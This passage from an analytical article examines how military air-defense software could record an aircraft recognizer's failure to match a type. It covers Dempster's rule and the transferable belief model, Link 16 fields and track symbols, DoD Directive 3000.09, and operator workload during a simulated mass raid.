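Suppose an aircraft's flight path supports "hostile" with a belief of 0.6, and the other 0.4 is uncommitted. The belief in "hostile" could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, depending on where the uncommitted part belongs. If the recognizer's reject means only "cannot tell", all its belief is uncommitted, and combining it with the flight path leaves 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged. The result is the same as if the reject had been logged as no evidence.

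Now suppose an IFF reply supports "friend" with 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The software multiplies each part of one source's belief by each part of the other's:

| Combination | Belief |
|---|---|
| Friend and uncommitted | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Hostile and uncommitted | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Uncommitted in both | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Friend and hostile, which is impossible | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

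Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part of the combined belief and divides the rest by 0.46, which gives 78 percent for friend, 13 percent for hostile and 9 percent uncommitted. The result looks fairly confident, even though 54 percent of the combined belief was discarded.

Farrell uses a well-known medical example to show how badly this can go wrong. One doctor gives a patient a 99 percent chance of migraine and a 1 percent chance of stroke. Another gives 99 percent to allergies and 1 percent to stroke. Dempster's rule, and Bayesian inference in the same form, combine these into 100 percent for stroke, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. Combining two recognizers with the same gap in their libraries could produce a wrong aircraft type in the same way. El-Mahassni, in *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination for Fusion*, gives a similar warning about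 software that identifies cyberattacks from a list wrongly thought to be complete.

Farrell's remedy is a variant called the transferable belief model, which keeps the contradictory part instead of discarding it. In the medical example, it assigns 99.99 percent to "none of these". The model has two weaknesses as a way to record a novelty reject, though it seems naturally suited to the task.

The contradiction may instead arise because one doctor is wrong, or because one sensor is faulty or detecting a different aircraft. Farrell partly allows for this by using a more cautious rule to combine evidence that may belong to a different track. A crew still cannot tell from the 99.99 percent figure whether to look for a new type of aircraft or repair a radar.

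The other weakness appears when the software has to make a decision. The formula Farrell gives for turning beliefs into probabilities divides each remaining belief by 1 minus the contradictory part. For the stroke, this gives 0.0001 ÷ 0.0001, which is again 100 percent. The contradictory part, which served as a warning, is lost unless the display shows it separately or the software stops when it gets too large.

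The formula also shares uncommitted belief equally among the possibilities. If a reject is the only evidence and it means "cannot tell", the aircraft is given a one-in-three chance of being hostile, and the same for friendly and neutral. On the quiet day, only 5 percent of all tracks and 18.5 percent of rejected ones were hostile. The crew would need to add the mix of traffic as further evidence, which brings back one of the numbers that made the NATO process hard to use.

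The missing-type problem is less serious for identity than for type. Every aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile, so a Bayesian calculation over those three groups covers every case, whereas a library of aircraft types will always be incomplete. The case for the transferable belief model is therefore strongest while software is working out the type. When the software then infers allegiance from type, measured reject rates are probably more useful than a large belief in "none of these".

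### Where existing systems could carry the reject

The Link 16 data network carries a track's identity and its type in separate fields. Farrell describes three levels of type: a category such as air or land, a platform such as fighter or destroyer, and a specific type such as the F-16. When a recognizer gives an ambiguity reject because it cannot choose between the F-16 and the F/A-18, it could still report "fighter" and leave the specific type blank. Farrell's article includes a method for choosing the most useful level to report.

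This arrangement favors recording the reject beside the identity, with the type information, because the recognizer is meant to name a type. But an empty type field could mean that the recognizer ran without naming a type, that it hasn't run yet, or that the ship has no recognizer. The field would need an entry for the reject and its cause.

The track symbols on the screen already have room to show a reject. The Department of Defense builds each symbol from a frame that shows identity, an icon that shows type, and optional text or graphics outside the frame, called amplifiers. A short amplifier such as "NO MATCH" or "2 TYPES" could report the reject without changing the frame or its color.

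Sharing the note with other units is harder. According to Bodenmüller, data links such as Link 16 pass on only the final identification, so the receiving unit cannot judge what it was based on. The NATO process instead lets units exchange the likelihoods behind a result, before anyone has interpreted them as friendly or hostile. Stroscher and Schneider point out that units can send much less data if they agree on standard sets of likelihoods in advance. Units could then send a reject and its cause as a short code.

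Units also need a way to settle disagreements about a track's identity. On Link 16, one unit is normally responsible for reporting each track. Another unit that holds a different identity can send a message to flag the difference, and a unit with the proper authority can settle it by order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have the area air defense commander set the policy on identification authority, which may be issued in the orders that govern the data links. If every reject reset a track to unknown, a ship with a weak recognizer would keep contradicting friend labels that other ships had established by IFF. Recording rejects in a separate field would avoid this conflict, because "friend" and "the recognizer found no match" can both be true.

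In the NATO process, the software automatically checks for conflicts and alerts the operator when it finds one. Bodenmüller lists several tests, including whether one source makes a kind of object very likely while another makes it very unlikely, and whether the combined evidence contradicts the expected traffic. The operator can also keep doubtful AIS data out of the calculation, since AIS is easy to fake. Crews could use the same control to exclude a recognizer with a technical fault.

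The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that one data link track can also stand for a formation of two or more aircraft. If the recognizer rejects one member of a friendly formation and the software resets the track, every aircraft in the formation loses its friend label. A note beside the identity could at least record how many members the recognizer had examined.

### Automatic identification and policy on autonomous weapons

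Automatic identification on Patriot, Aegis ships and aircraft carriers already carries the risk of mistaken identity that joint doctrine warns about. Several of the five designs could increase that risk. Automatic resets would remove friend labels and, under weapons tight, would also protect hostile aircraft. An automatic calculation could turn a reject into "hostile", and a weapon in an automatic firing mode might then launch before anyone saw that the recognizer had failed.

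Hawley uses the term "undisciplined automation" for systems whose designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators. Patriot's designers paid little explicit attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Resolving a reject is this kind of task. Before fielding a recognizer, designers should work out who will check its rejects, with what information and in how many seconds, and then test whether crews can do it.

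The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets American policy on such weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapons must pass realistic tests and have controls that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must break off or get further input from an operator.

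Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 text exempts from this review certain operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or installations against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis seem to qualify when their crews use them this way. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements for human judgment and testing.

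The 2023 directive governs weapons and does not assign labels to tracks. A recognizer whose output can trigger a launch raises many questions under it, while one that only advises a crew may raise few. The directive's requirement for understandable controls supports showing rejects to operators, who can't properly judge a "hostile" label without knowing that it came partly from a failed match.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 guidance on identification has no rule for labeling a track when a recognizer returns no name. The commander of each operation sets the criteria. ALSSA keeps some appendices to its 2023 air defense manual on a classified network, so crews may have a rule that the public cannot read. A designer working only from the public guidance would have to ask the commander's staff to write a rule.

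### Extra information in a mass attack

The strongest practical objection to a separate field is that crews will not have time to read it. In the invented raid, the recognizer rejects about 42 of every 100 tracks. If an operator needs two seconds to read each note, reading them all takes 83 seconds. A cruise missile first detected 15 miles away at 500 knots arrives in 108 seconds, so a crew that read every note would have about 25 seconds left to defend the ship.

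However, a separate field does not add to the seven identities, and a crew can fire or hold fire without reading it. The display could show the field only when it might change a decision, for example on a track presumed friendly because of its route, but not on one that had just launched a missile. Before a raid, when there is more time to think, commanders can also decide how much weight to give each cause of a reject. Stroscher and Schneider prepared different loss tables for different alert states, and Bodenmüller added tables for targets that enter a self-defense zone.

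Decisions made in advance can be out of date by the time an attack comes. A table written before the new friendly drones arrived would still list "hostile" as the recommended identity for many of them, and the crew would be unlikely to notice if the display hid the notes. Somebody should therefore review the reject rates whenever a unit joins or leaves the defense.

Showing reliability and identity together worked better in the Canadian rifle experiments, which suggests placing the note right next to the track symbol rather than in another window. Those experiments did not involve a screen full of tracks, so how much the note would hinder operators in a raid is still unknown. A navy could measure this by running the same simulated raids with and without the note and counting both the attackers that get through and the friendly aircraft hit.
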